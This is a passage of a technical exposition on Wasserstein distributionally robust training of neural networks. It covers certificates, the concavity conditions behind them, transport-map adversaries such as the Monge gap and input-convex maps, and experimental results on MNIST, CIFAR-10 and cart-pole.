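The formula predates this proof. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved it for very general costs, with insurance and similar risk calculations in mind. A few days after they posted their paper, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) independently published a very similar result in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. Gao and Kleywegt's proof constructs distributions arbitrarily close to the worst case, which shows what the worst case looks like. If a worst-case distribution exists for a sample of $N$ points, then there is one on at most $N+1$ points. It moves all the probability at each sample point to a single destination, except that the probability at one point may be split between two.

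Blanchet and Murthy also work out the case where the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, which we can check against the earlier example of four inputs at distances 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3 from the nearest wrong label. With squared cost $s$ to reach an error, the penalised loss is $\max(0, 1-\lambda s)$, since moving is only worth it when $\lambda s < 1$. At $\rho = 1$ the best price is $\lambda = 1/9$, and the bound is

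$$\tfrac19 + \tfrac14\,(0.972+0.972+0.84+0) \approx 0.807$$

That is an accuracy of about 19%, the same figure we found earlier by using the budget greedily. The fourth input is the one that splits. Its transport cost is 9, so at this penalty the adversary does equally well whether or not it moves the input.

### The training algorithm

Sinha and colleagues turned the formula into a training method by not insisting on a particular budget. They fix $\lambda$ and minimise the average penalised loss over the weights $\theta$. With squared Euclidean cost, one training step goes like this:

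1. Draw a training example $(x_0, y)$ and set $x = x_0$.
2. Repeat 15 times, with step size $\eta$: $\;x \leftarrow x + \eta\big(\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y) - 2\lambda(x-x_0)\big)$.
3. Update the weights, with step size $\alpha$: $\;\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x,y)$.

The second line is gradient ascent on the penalised loss. The first term pushes the image towards higher loss and the second pulls it back towards where it started. PGD also climbs the loss, but it clips every image to the same distance $\varepsilon$. Here nothing clips the image, and it comes to rest where the two terms balance:

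$$x - x_0 = \frac{\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y)}{2\lambda}$$

An image therefore moves far if the loss is steep at its destination and hardly at all if the loss is flat there. The method divides the movement between examples in this way, without a set budget for each.

The update in the third line is correct if the moved image $x$ is the only peak of the penalised loss, even though it ignores how $x$ depends on $\theta$. The slope in $x$ is zero at a peak, so when a small change in $\theta$ shifts the peak, the shift has no first-order effect on the penalised loss. With two equally high peaks, a tiny change in $\theta$ could make $x$ jump from one to the other, and the argument would fail.

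### When the inner search has a single peak

Whether there is only one peak depends on how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. Let $L_{xx}$ be the Lipschitz constant of that gradient with respect to the input:

$$\|\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y)-\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x',y)\|_2 \le L_{xx}\|x-x'\|_2$$

This is a different constant from $L$, which limits the change in the loss itself. Along any straight line through the input space, the loss curves upwards by at most $L_{xx}$. Subtracting $\lambda\|x-x_0\|_2^2$ takes away a curvature of $2\lambda$. So if

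$$\lambda > \frac{L_{xx}}{2}$$

the penalised objective curves downwards everywhere. It is then strongly concave, which means that it has exactly one peak and that gradient ascent, with a suitable step size, removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error at each step. In the worked example $L_{xx} = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes 30% of the distance to the peak at 4, and 15 steps from 3 end within 0.005 of it. At $\lambda = 1/2$, the objective for the same starting point is a rising straight line with no peak, and the penalised loss is infinite.

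Sinha and colleagues state the condition as $\lambda \ge L_{xx}$ because they allow any cost with curvature of at least 1. Squared distance has curvature 2, which halves the threshold.

They also prove that training converges when $\lambda$ is above the threshold. The average squared gradient of the objective shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ with the number of updates $T$, as in ordinary training. The weights approach a stationary point, which may not be the best one. Errors in the inner search leave a remainder that more training doesn't remove, and the bound on this remainder grows as $\lambda$ decreases towards the threshold. In their implementation, training takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

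ReLU networks do not meet the condition, because the slope of the ReLU activation function, $\max(0,t)$, jumps from 0 to 1 at $t=0$. There is therefore no finite $L_{xx}$, and no $\lambda$ is high enough. Suppose the loss is $\max(0,x)$, with $\lambda=1$ and a data point at $-0.1$. The slope there is zero, so gradient ascent does not move and returns a penalised loss of 0, whereas moving to 0.4 would give $0.4-0.25=0.15$. A higher $\lambda$ narrows the region beside the kink where this happens but never removes it. Sinha and colleagues also prove that finding the worst change within a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

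They recommend smooth activation functions such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals $t$ for positive $t$ and $e^t-1$ for negative $t$. Its slope has no jump. If we replace ReLU with ELU in the example, $L_{xx}$ is 1, so $\lambda=1$ is above the threshold, and gradient ascent climbs from $-0.1$ to 0.4.

A smooth network has a finite $L_{xx}$ on any bounded set of inputs, but to use the condition we need a number for it. In a 2020 revision of the paper, Sinha and colleagues derive one from the layers. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For a network of $J$ ELU layers with spectral norms $s_1,\dots,s_J$, write $a_j = s_1 s_2\cdots s_j$. Their bound for the cross-entropy loss is then

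$$L_{xx} \le \sqrt2\,a_J\,(a_1+\dots+a_J) + a_J^2$$

With three layers of norm 2, this bound is about 222, and with six such layers it is about 15,500. The penalty $\lambda$ must exceed half the bound. They warn that the bound can be far too loose for deep networks, and that a $\lambda$ chosen this way may bring no noticeable robustness.

### Reading the certificate from the moved samples

To compute the certificate, keep the trained weights fixed and run the inner search once for each of the $n$ sample points. Let $T(x_i)$ be the place where $x_i$ ends up. The achieved budget is the average cost of these moves:

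$$\hat\rho = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c\big(x_i, T(x_i)\big)$$

When we put $\hat\rho$ into the dual bound, the terms with $\lambda$ cancel:

$$\lambda\hat\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell(T(x_i))-\lambda\,c\big(x_i,T(x_i)\big)\Big] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(T(x_i))$$

So the certificate at budget $\hat\rho$ is the average loss on the moved samples, like the 4 in the worked example. It is exact for that sample if each $T(x_i)$ is the best destination, because the moved samples form a distribution in the ball. For any other budget $\rho$, the certificate is this average plus $\lambda(\rho-\hat\rho)$.

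The $\lambda$ in the certificate can differ from the one used in training. One can repeat the search with several values of $\lambda$, all above the threshold, and keep the lowest bound for the chosen budget.

The certificate also bounds the average loss under a pointwise adversary, which may move every input by up to $\sqrt\rho$, but this bound is a little loose. In the worked example with $\rho=0.5$, a pointwise adversary can raise the average loss to at most 3.56, while the certificate is 4. As before, a bound for the whole population also needs an error term for sampling.

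### When the number is not a certificate

A certificate requires an upper bound on the penalised loss $\varphi_\lambda(x_0)$, but gradient ascent gives a lower bound. The value at the point $\hat x$ it reaches, $\ell(\hat x)-\lambda c(x_0,\hat x)$, is at most $\varphi_\lambda(x_0)$, and the two are equal only if $\hat x$ maximises $\ell(x)-\lambda c(x_0,x)$ over $x$.

Strong concavity makes this shortfall harmless. If the gradient of the penalised objective at $\hat x$ has length $g$, then

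$$\varphi_\lambda(x_0) \le \ell(\hat x)-\lambda c(x_0,\hat x) + \frac{g^2}{2(2\lambda-L_{xx})}$$

Suppose we stop the search in the worked example early, at 3.9 instead of 4. The value there is 5.985 and the gradient is 0.3, so the correction is $0.09/6=0.015$ and the bound is 6, the exact value. With this correction, the certificate is rigorous after any finite number of steps, provided we have a valid upper bound on $L_{xx}$.

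Without concavity there is no such correction, and the result can be false. In the earlier ReLU example, with all the data at $-0.1$ and a budget of 0.04, the search at $\lambda=1$ returns a penalised loss of 0, so the computed "certificate" is $1\times0.04+0=0.04$. But moving the data by 0.2 uses exactly the budget and raises the loss to 0.1. The search returns 0 at every $\lambda$, so the lowest bound comes from $\lambda=0$ and is 0, even further below the attainable loss.

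A better search, for example with a learned transport map, reduces the shortfall but still gives only a lower bound on $\varphi_\lambda$. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of the loss gives an upper bound, because moving a distance $d$ gains at most $Ld-\lambda d^2$, which is never more than $L^2/(4\lambda)$. If we add $\lambda\rho$ and choose the best $\lambda$, the total increase is at most $L\sqrt\rho = L\varepsilon$, which is the simple Lipschitz certificate from the beginning. This certificate needs no search and no concavity, but it is only as tight as the known bound on $L$.

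### What the experiments found

Sinha and colleagues began with points in the plane, where they could see the result. They drew the points from a Gaussian distribution, labelled them by whether they lay inside a circle of radius $\sqrt2$, and removed a ring around the circle to leave a wide gap between the classes. About 70% of the remaining points were inside the circle. They trained networks with two tiny hidden layers, using either ReLU or ELU activations, and set $\lambda=2$.

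Ordinary training and training with fast gradient steps produced lopsided boundaries between the classes. The penalty method moved the boundary further out, which makes sense because most of the points an adversary could push across it start on the inside. The boundary was also evenly round with ELU, but kept some irregularities with ReLU. For the ELU network, $\lambda=2$ made the adversary's maximization problem strongly concave over the training data, and the certificate was almost equal to the worst-case loss on test data near the achieved budget.

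The MNIST experiment used a small convolutional network with ELU activations and a $\lambda$ of about 0.37. The competing methods were given the same budget that the penalty-trained network had achieved. All methods kept at least 99% accuracy on unaltered digits, and the penalty method had the lowest error under PGD attacks in both the $\ell_2$ and the $\ell_\infty$ norm. In another test, the penalty on movement was lowered until each network misclassified a digit. The penalty-trained network's errors looked reasonable to a person because the altered image resembled the wrong digit, which happened less consistently with the other networks.

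The MNIST certificate stayed above the measured worst-case test loss at every plotted budget. But $\lambda$ was not set high enough to guarantee concavity, so the 2020 revision calls this experiment "unprincipled". After training, concavity held for 98% of the training points. If the loss at the other 2% could reach 10, say, the true worst case could exceed the computed certificate by as much as 0.2. The suggested check for concavity is also approximate, because it looks at the second derivatives only at each data point, not everywhere the search could go. The measured test loss can't confirm the certificate either, because it comes from the same kind of search and is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case. The MNIST curves are decent evidence that the certificate is about right, but not a proof.

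Larger budgets weakened the results. With $\lambda$ halved, concavity failed for more than 10% of the data, and the differences between the training methods became less clear. Sinha and colleagues also compared their network with networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. At a large training budget, their network did better on unaltered images and against imperceptible attacks, but worse against large attacks, especially in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Lowering $\lambda$ further brought diminishing gains, as one would expect if the search was finding less of the true worst case.

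They also tried squared $\ell_\infty$ distance as the ground cost. This cost depends only on the pixel that changed the most, so subtracting it adds no curvature in most directions, and the concavity argument fails no matter how large $\lambda$ is. They had to use a substitute algorithm without a guarantee, and the results showed similar trends.

The last experiment in the original paper tested a controller trained with Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how good each action is in each situation. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. During training, an adversary could change the system's next state to a worse one, subject to a penalty. The table shows the average number of steps the controller kept the pole up over 1,000 trials, each capped at 400 steps.

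| Change to the system | Ordinary training | Training with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are large improvements under changes the controller had not encountered in training. However, the experiments tested only three changes and compared the method only with ordinary training, and the results come with no certificate. The robust controller also learned faster in the unchanged system, perhaps because the adversary made it explore more.

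The 2020 revision shows how hard it is to keep the guarantee in a large network. Sinha and colleagues used 2,000 photographs of dogs from 120 breeds and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers. Their bound on $L_{xx}$ was useless for the whole network, even with smooth activations, so they froze most of the network and let the adversary alter only the features computed by the frozen part, about 100,000 numbers per photograph. For the small classifier on top, the smoothness bound was 822.5, so any $\lambda$ above 411 would have been enough, and they used 100,000. With that $\lambda$, the features move by only the loss gradient divided by 200,000. The guarantee therefore covers only tiny changes to the features, and extending it to photographs would also require a bound on how fast the features change with the pixels. They then trained the whole network against changes to the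 pixels with $\lambda=1$. This network was competitive with other methods under attack, but had no guarantee.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) also write, in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, that the Wasserstein certificate is tractable only for small networks with a known bound on the smoothness, and that for larger ones it becomes impossible to compute or too loose to be meaningful. Their certificate needs only the mean and variance of a bounded loss, and it works for networks of any kind, including large ImageNet classifiers. To achieve this, they measure change by the Hellinger distance, which, like the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares how much probability two distributions give to the same points. Their certificate therefore suits changes in how often familiar cases occur, but it cannot replace a certificate against small movements of the inputs.

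## Learning transport maps for a stronger adversary

If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is high enough to make the inner search reliable, the adversary can barely move the data. Each point moves by the loss gradient divided by $2\lambda$, which is at most $L/(2\lambda)$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. When $\lambda$ is above the concavity threshold of $L_{xx}/2$, this distance is less than $L/L_{xx}$. In the earlier example of six ELU layers with spectral norm 2, the bound on $L_{xx}$ was about 15,500, and the same norms limit $L$ to $64\sqrt2 \approx 91$. A $\lambda$ chosen from these bounds keeps every image within 0.006 of its original position, while the usual $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5.

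With a smaller $\lambda$, the penalised loss can have many peaks, and gradient ascent stops at whichever one it reaches first. Many methods use gradient ascent anyway. For example, *Distributionally Robust Schrödinger Bridge* (2026) runs a separate ascent for every sample and tunes $\lambda$ between batches, lowering it when the average squared movement is below the budget and raising it when the average is above.

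### One map instead of many searches

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues rewrite the adversary's problem as a search for a single transport map $T$:

$$\max_T \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell(T(x_i)) - \lambda\,\|T(x_i)-x_i\|_2^2\Big]$$

Each term depends only on where $T$ sends one data point, so the maximum is still the average penalised loss. But we can now ask whether a map moves the points more than necessary, which depends on all the points at once. The shortfall of $T$ is the gap between this maximum and the value $T$ achieves.

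The shortfall limits what training can achieve. Suppose the loss is convex in the weights, its gradient with respect to them has length at most $G$, and training starts at distance $D$ from the best weights. After $H$ steps of gradient descent with a suitable step size, the averaged weights have a penalised worst-case loss within

$$\frac{GD}{\sqrt H} + \text{average shortfall}$$

of the best possible. More steps shrink the first term and do nothing to the second. Neural networks are not convex in their weights, though Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues expect something similar near a local minimum.

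### Cyclical monotonicity and the Monge gap

A map is cyclically monotone if no reshuffling of destinations among any finite group of starting points lowers the total squared distance. For every permutation $\sigma$ of the group,

$$\sum_i \|x_i - T(x_i)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \|x_i - T(x_{\sigma(i)})\|_2^2$$

For two points, expanding the squares turns this into $\langle T(x_1)-T(x_2),\, x_1-x_2\rangle \ge 0$. On a line, the inequality means that the map never reverses the order of two points, as in the uncrossed plan from the first transport example.

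Cyclically monotone maps are the gradients of convex functions (or subgradients, where the function has a kink), a fact used later to build them. By Brenier's theorem, if the starting distribution has a density, exactly one optimal transport map carries it to a given target at the least average squared distance, and that map is the gradient of a convex function. The theorem does not apply directly to a finite sample, which has no density.

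The Monge gap, which Uscidda and Cuturi introduced in *The Monge Gap* (2023), measures the transport cost that a map wastes. If $T$ moves the distribution $P$ to $Q$, the gap is

$$\mathcal M(T) = \mathbb E_P\|x-T(x)\|_2^2 - W_2(P,Q)^2$$

On a sample of equally weighted points, $W_2^2$ is the lowest mean squared distance that any permutation of the destinations can achieve, so the gap is zero exactly when $T$ is cyclically monotone on the sample.

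The best adversarial map $T^*$ always has this property, and the proof takes a few lines. Since $T^*(x_i)$ is the best destination for $x_i$, it is at least as good for $x_i$ as the destination of any other point:

$$\ell(T^*(x_i)) - \lambda\|T^*(x_i)-x_i\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \ell(T^*(x_{\sigma(i)})) - \lambda\|T^*(x_{\sigma(i)})-x_i\|_2^2$$

When we sum this over $i$, both sides contain the same losses in a different order. The losses cancel, and the remaining inequality is the definition of cyclical monotonicity. This holds without assuming a density or concavity.

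A similar comparison shows that the adversary's objective under $T$ is at least $\lambda\,\mathcal M(T)$ below its optimum. Under $T$, the objective is $\mathbb E_Q[\ell]$ minus $\lambda$ times the map's average transport cost. Reaching the same $Q$ by the cheapest coupling would give $\mathbb E_Q[\ell] - \lambda W_2(P,Q)^2$, which is larger by exactly $\lambda\,\mathcal M(T)$. The shortfall can be much larger than this bound, since the identity map has a Monge gap of zero but does not increase the loss.

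The losses cancel only if every point has the same loss function. This fails for classifiers with fixed labels, because the loss at a destination depends on the label of the image that arrives there. For example, if a cat image is at 0 and a dog image is at 1 on a line, and the cat's loss rises steeply to the right while the dog's rises steeply to the left, the best attack moves them past each other. The result therefore holds within each class, but the best map across classes may well break the rule.

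### Two particles that cross

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give a small example in which ordinary ascent fails. The loss in the plane consists of two hills:

$$\ell(u,v) = 200\,e^{-(u-6)^2/64-(v-2)^2} + 500\,e^{-(u+6)^2/64-(v+2)^2}$$

Both hills are long horizontally and narrow vertically. The data points are $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and $\lambda=3$. The first point starts near the ridge of the low hill, climbs it and stops at $(2.17, 1.98)$. The second climbs the high hill and stops at $(-3.96,-2.00)$. The inner product of the two differences is

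$$\langle T(x_1)-T(x_2),\,x_1-x_2\rangle = -4.32$$

which is negative, so the map is not cyclically monotone. With two points the Monge gap equals this number without its sign, 4.32, and the shortfall is at least $3\times4.32\approx13$.

We can work out what each repair would gain:

| Destinations | Average loss minus penalty |
|---|---|
| Where ascent left them | 259 |
| The same two, swapped | 272 |
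| Both at $(-3.96,-2.00)$ | 403 |
| Both on the high hill, after further ascent | 405 |

Swapping the destinations removes the Monge gap and gains the expected 13. But the true shortfall is about 147, and most of it disappears only when both points go to the high hill. The violation of cyclical monotonicity shows that there is a problem, but it accounts for less than a tenth of the shortfall.

In one dimension, particles cannot cross in this way if the ascent steps are small enough. If two particles met, the loss would push both equally and the penalty would pull each towards its own starting point, so they would separate in their original order.

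A bad map can also stop training. Suppose the training loss is the two-hill loss minus a constant $b$, all multiplied by a single weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and training starts at $\theta=1$. The gradient for $\theta$ is the average hill height at the destinations, minus $b$. If $b$ is 314, the average height where ordinary ascent stops, the gradient is zero and $\theta$ never changes. With both points on the high hill, the average height is 476, so the gradient is positive and training lowers $\theta$.

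### Reassignment across a batch

The first remedy lets the examples in a batch share the places that their searches have found. The method, multi-start particle ascent, works like this:

1. Draw a batch of $B$ examples and put a candidate $z_i$ at each $x_i$.
2. For every $i$, compare all $B$ candidates and move $z_i$ to the one with the largest $\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-x_i\|_2^2$.
3. Take $K$ ascent steps from each $z_i$, with the penalty still measured from $x_i$.
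4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $R$ rounds, then do step 2 once more.
5. Update the network's weights with the gradient of the loss at the final $z_i$.

Several examples may pick the same candidate. In the two-hill example, the first reassignment moves the candidate for $(-1,1)$ to the other data point. The higher loss there outweighs the penalty, so the candidate's value rises from 34 to 62. Ascent from there leads up the high hill.

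After the last reassignment, switching any example to another's destination would not improve its objective. If all examples share one loss function, summing the corresponding inequalities, as in the proof above, shows that the map is cyclically monotone on the batch.

The first of two theorems about the method concerns an ideal version in which every ascent reaches a stationary point. Each round that changes anything then raises the value of at least one example and lowers none. If the loss is analytic, as it is with Softplus or sigmoid activations but not with ReLU or ELU, each example has only finitely many possible values at stationary points, so the process stops after finitely many rounds. There is no such guarantee when the number of ascent steps is limited.

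The second theorem holds for every $\lambda>0$. If the data come from a distribution with positive density everywhere and the loss has a finite $L_{xx}$, the probability that the shortfall exceeds a tolerance $\tau$ tends to zero as the batch grows. This is because a large enough batch almost always contains another example within $\sqrt{\tau/(L_{xx}+2\lambda)}$ of the best destination, which can be used in a reassignment. However, in $m$ dimensions, the required batch size grows at least as fast as $\tau^{-m/2}$. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so a tenfold smaller tolerance needs a batch $10^{1536}$ times larger, while the experiments used batches of 256 images.

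At such sizes the method can do worse than plain ascent, because the first reassignment may move a candidate out of a good region to a point that only looks better at the start. Ascending first would prevent this, but the second theorem would no longer apply. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried both orders and found that reassigning first gave the smaller shortfall.

They also ran a least-squares problem with one uncertain number. Reassignment did better than plain ascent, even though plain ascent is already monotone there. This fits the two-hill table, where much of the benefit also comes from having more starting points.

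### A map built from a convex function

Reassignment finds destinations only for the examples in the batch. The second remedy learns a map that works on any input. It uses an input-convex neural network, a network $\psi$ with a single output that is always a convex function of its input, and sets $T=\nabla\psi$. The map is then cyclically monotone whatever the weights are. With $J$ hidden layers $h_1,\dots,h_J$, the network computes

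$$h_1 = s(W_0x+b_0), \qquad h_{k+1} = s\big(e^{V_k}h_k + W_kx + b_k\big)$$

$$\psi(x) = (e^{v})^\top h_J + \tfrac12 x^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(\delta^2)+A^\top A\big)x + w^\top x + b$$

Here $s$ is the Softplus function $\log(1+e^t)$, and the exponentials apply to each entry separately, so the weights on $h_k$ are always positive.

The function $\psi$ is convex because each layer preserves convexity and the quadratic term is also convex. The first layer starts from an affine function of $x$, which is convex. Softplus is convex and increasing, so applying it to a convex function gives another convex function. Sums of convex functions with positive weights are also convex, so the later layers remain convex. The matrices $W_k$ multiply $x$ directly, so their entries may have either sign. The quadratic term is convex because its matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

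For example, let $\psi(x)=\log(1+e^x)+x^2/2$ on the real line. Its derivative is $T(x)=x+1/(1+e^{-x})$, which sends 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 3.95. Every point moves right by a different amount, and none overtakes another.

Positive weights make these networks hard to train, because signals add up from layer to layer instead of cancelling. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues set the mean and variance of the initial weights to keep the signal at a stable size, and use the direct connections from $x$ to cancel the remaining offset. They also start $\psi$ close to $\frac12\|x\|_2^2$, whose gradient is $x$ itself, so the first adversary barely moves the data. Training then alternates between 20 ascent steps on the map's weights and one descent step on the classifier's. The algorithm sets the map's step size from the curvature measured in the latest step, and halves it whenever the gain falls too far below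 the amount expected from the slope.

On CIFAR-10, the size of the quadratic term mattered a lot when the hidden layers were small. With four hidden layers of 64 units, accuracy under PGD rose from 47.56% when $A$ had 16 rows to 58.11% when it had 512. With much larger hidden layers, accuracy stayed between 57% and 59% as the number of rows varied from 8 to 512, so it seems enough for either the quadratic term or the hidden layers to be large.

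The map is one function, so training can keep using it when the penalty changes. Lowering $\lambda$ in five stages from 60 to 30 without resetting the map raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 57.71% to 58.92%. The learned changes also affect other networks. An adversary trained against one ResNet-18 made it misclassify 2,336 of 9,085 test images, and four other ResNets misclassified 82% to 91% of those altered images. Four vision transformers, a different type of network, misclassified 73% to 81% of them.

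### Other ways to strengthen the search

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add an entropy term to the transport cost, which rewards the adversary for spreading each data point over many destinations. With entropy weight $\kappa$, the worst-case density of destinations for a point $x$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\ell(x')-\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2}{\lambda\kappa}\Big)$$

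As $\kappa$ shrinks, the density concentrates on the highest peak. They argue that the spread-out worst cases are more reasonable and make the method less conservative. In place of the penalised loss, this approach uses

$$\lambda\kappa\,\log\mathbb E\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\ell(x')}{\lambda\kappa}\Big)\Big]$$

where $x'$ is $x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\kappa/2$ per coordinate. This can lie above or below $\varphi_\lambda(x)$, depending on how the loss curves around $x$, so it does not bound the Wasserstein worst case. An estimate from samples is also too low on average, because the logarithm of a sample mean underestimates the logarithm of the true mean. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, adds that the theory for such methods often assumes a bounded loss, and proposes algorithms that sample the worst-case distribution directly.

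Direct sampling is also the idea of Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their simplest sampler adds random noise to each ascent step:

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\big(\nabla\ell(x)-2\lambda(x-x_0)\big)+\sqrt{2\eta\lambda\kappa}\;\xi$$

With $\kappa=0$ the noise vanishes and the step is the one Sinha and colleagues use. A more elaborate version, the Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao sampler, runs several particles per image, copying those that do well and removing those that do badly, which helps the search escape a poor local maximum. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, at an $\ell_2$ attack strength of 0.01 on the paper's scale, this sampler reduced error from 47.8% with per-sample ascent to 20.6%, but error on unaltered images rose from 6.3% to 11.1%. PGD was the only attack used to test robustness.

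Other methods learn a map without the convexity constraint. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, update the classifier and the moved samples in a single loop, without finishing each ascent, and fit a neural network to the moved samples by least squares. They prove convergence for any penalty under various conditions, but only to a stationary point, and their theory assumes that the data distribution has a density. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compose invertible networks, trained block by block, that map the data distribution to a continuous worst-case distribution from which one can draw new samples. *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space* (2025) applies such a map to the output of a pre-trained image generator to make synthetic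 images that a classifier mislabels. These images are useful for stress tests, which require new hard cases but not a bound.

### Results on images

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared most of these approaches on CIFAR-10. They started from a ResNet-18 trained on unaltered images for 200 epochs and trained it for another 50 with each method, using $\lambda=30$ for the penalised ones. The attacks in the table could move each image by up to 0.5 in $\ell_2$ distance. The last column is the average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity.

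| Training method | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% | 81.92% |
| Unconstrained neural map | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% | 77.26% |
| Per-sample ascent | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 79.20% |
| Sinkhorn | 90.00% | 53.12% | 49.61% | 79.41% |
| Standard adversarial | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 79.89% |
| Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao | 91.03% | 53.28% | 50.37% | 81.10% |
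| Ascent with reassignment | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 83.23% |
| Input-convex map | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 82.77% |

The two new methods lead on every measure except accuracy on unaltered images, and they are the only robust methods that beat ordinary training on corrupted images. Ordinary training is still clearly ahead on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, with 87.12% against 82.56% for the input-convex map. The "unconstrained neural map" trains its network directly on the adversary's objective rather than by least squares, so its poor result is not evidence against Cheng and colleagues' method. The comparison also omits the extra techniques used in the strongest published defences, so its figures are best compared with one another.

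It is less clear whether transport geometry explains the gains. The estimated Monge gap was 0.0000001 for the input-convex map, 0.0005 for reassignment and 0.0008 for both per-sample ascent and standard adversarial training. But standard adversarial training moves no image further than 0.5, so swapping two images' destinations can make the transport more efficient only if the images lie within a distance of 1. That is a root-mean-square difference of under five brightness levels out of 255, and distinct photographs are practically never that similar. The true gap for standard adversarial training is therefore probably zero, and the 0.0008 is probably an error from estimating the gap with an entropy-smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance.

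By the same arithmetic, reassignment should almost never give an image another image's destination. At $\lambda=30$, moving an image a distance of 3 incurs a penalty of 270, and the cross-entropy reaches 270 only if the network gives the true label a probability of $e^{-270}$. The reassignment method also took 30 ascent steps of fixed size, against 20 adaptive ones for per-sample ascent, and this difference may explain more of its 5.6-point lead under AutoAttack than the reassignments do. Running the method with the same steps but no reassignment would show whether it does.

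The input-convex map has a larger lead, 13 points over the unconstrained network, but the cause is again uncertain. Its parameter counts imply that it takes only the 3,072 pixel values as input, without the label, so it enforces monotonicity across classes, where the theorem does not require it. The unconstrained network had the same depth and width but no quadratic term. That term mattered a great deal in the smaller networks, so some of the gap may come from it and from starting near the identity map.

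### Results in control

In the cart-pole task, the adversary chose the mass and length of the pole. The table shows the average number of steps for which a controller trained with $\lambda=1$ kept the pole up, over 1,000 trials of at most 1,000 steps each.

| Training method | Original | Heavy pole | Short pole | Strong gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 186 | 179 | 156 | 158 |
| Per-sample ascent | 342 | 279 | 236 | 238 |
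| Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao | 435 | 338 | 276 | 287 |
| Ascent with reassignment | 570 | 426 | 342 | 340 |
| Input-convex map | 829 | 725 | 562 | 473 |

The order of the top two stayed the same at $\lambda=0.1$ and $0.5$. The differences are big, but the ordinary controller fails early even with the original pole, so some of the improvement probably comes from faster learning rather than robustness. The geometry is again uncertain, because the method wraps the convex function's gradient in sigmoid functions to keep mass and length within physical limits, and the combined map need not be cyclically monotone. A true Monge gap cannot be negative, but one estimate for this task is $-0.049$, which is larger in magnitude than most of the other estimates.

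### Better attacks are still lower bounds

None of these methods produces a certificate, because a learned map, like gradient ascent, gives only a lower bound on the penalised loss. The worst-case loss is at least the average loss on the moved sample, and a small Monge gap makes this bound slightly sharper. In the two-hill example, the particles travel an average squared distance of 18.3, but the optimal plan to the same destinations averages only 14.0, so the adversary can reach the loss at those destinations with a budget of 14.0.

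In principle, the second reassignment theorem could provide the missing upper bound. If the shortfall is at most $\tau$ with high probability, the value found plus $\tau$ is an upper bound with the same probability, but the batch sizes the theorem needs make this useless for images.

The accuracies in the CIFAR-10 table also come from attacks, so 57.71% is an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy. The difference between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack is small, at 0.4 points for the input-convex map against 3.55 for per-sample ascent. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, includes a random search that never uses gradients, so the close agreement is good evidence that the network is not merely hiding its gradients from PGD. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues go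 too far when they write that it "certifies" that the gain is genuine, because it does not show how the network would fare against attacks that neither method tries. The dummy-class defence scored about as high under AutoAttack, then lost half its accuracy to an attack designed for it.

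## Training networks whose output cannot change faster than their input

Training can also use optimal transport without an adversary. The network learns to measure the transport distance between two classes, which works only if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, meaning that its output never changes faster than its input. The same constraint gives every input a certified radius from a single run of the network, without an inner search that could miss the worst perturbation.

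### Two classes and the largest difference in score

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the inputs in two classes. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein formula is

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le 1}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f]\Big\}$$

Here $f$ gives each input a score, and the supremum is over all 1-Lipschitz functions, meaning those with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The least average distance between the classes equals the largest difference between their average scores.

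One direction follows from the simple Lipschitz certificate. Moving $P$ onto $Q$ changes the average score by at most the average distance moved, so the difference in average scores cannot exceed the average distance under any plan. In the first transport example, $P$ was split between 0 and 3 and $Q$ between 1 and 5. The function $f(x)=-x$ has an average score of $-1.5$ on $P$ and $-3$ on $Q$. The difference of 1.5 equals the average distance under the uncrossed plan, so both the function and the plan are optimal.

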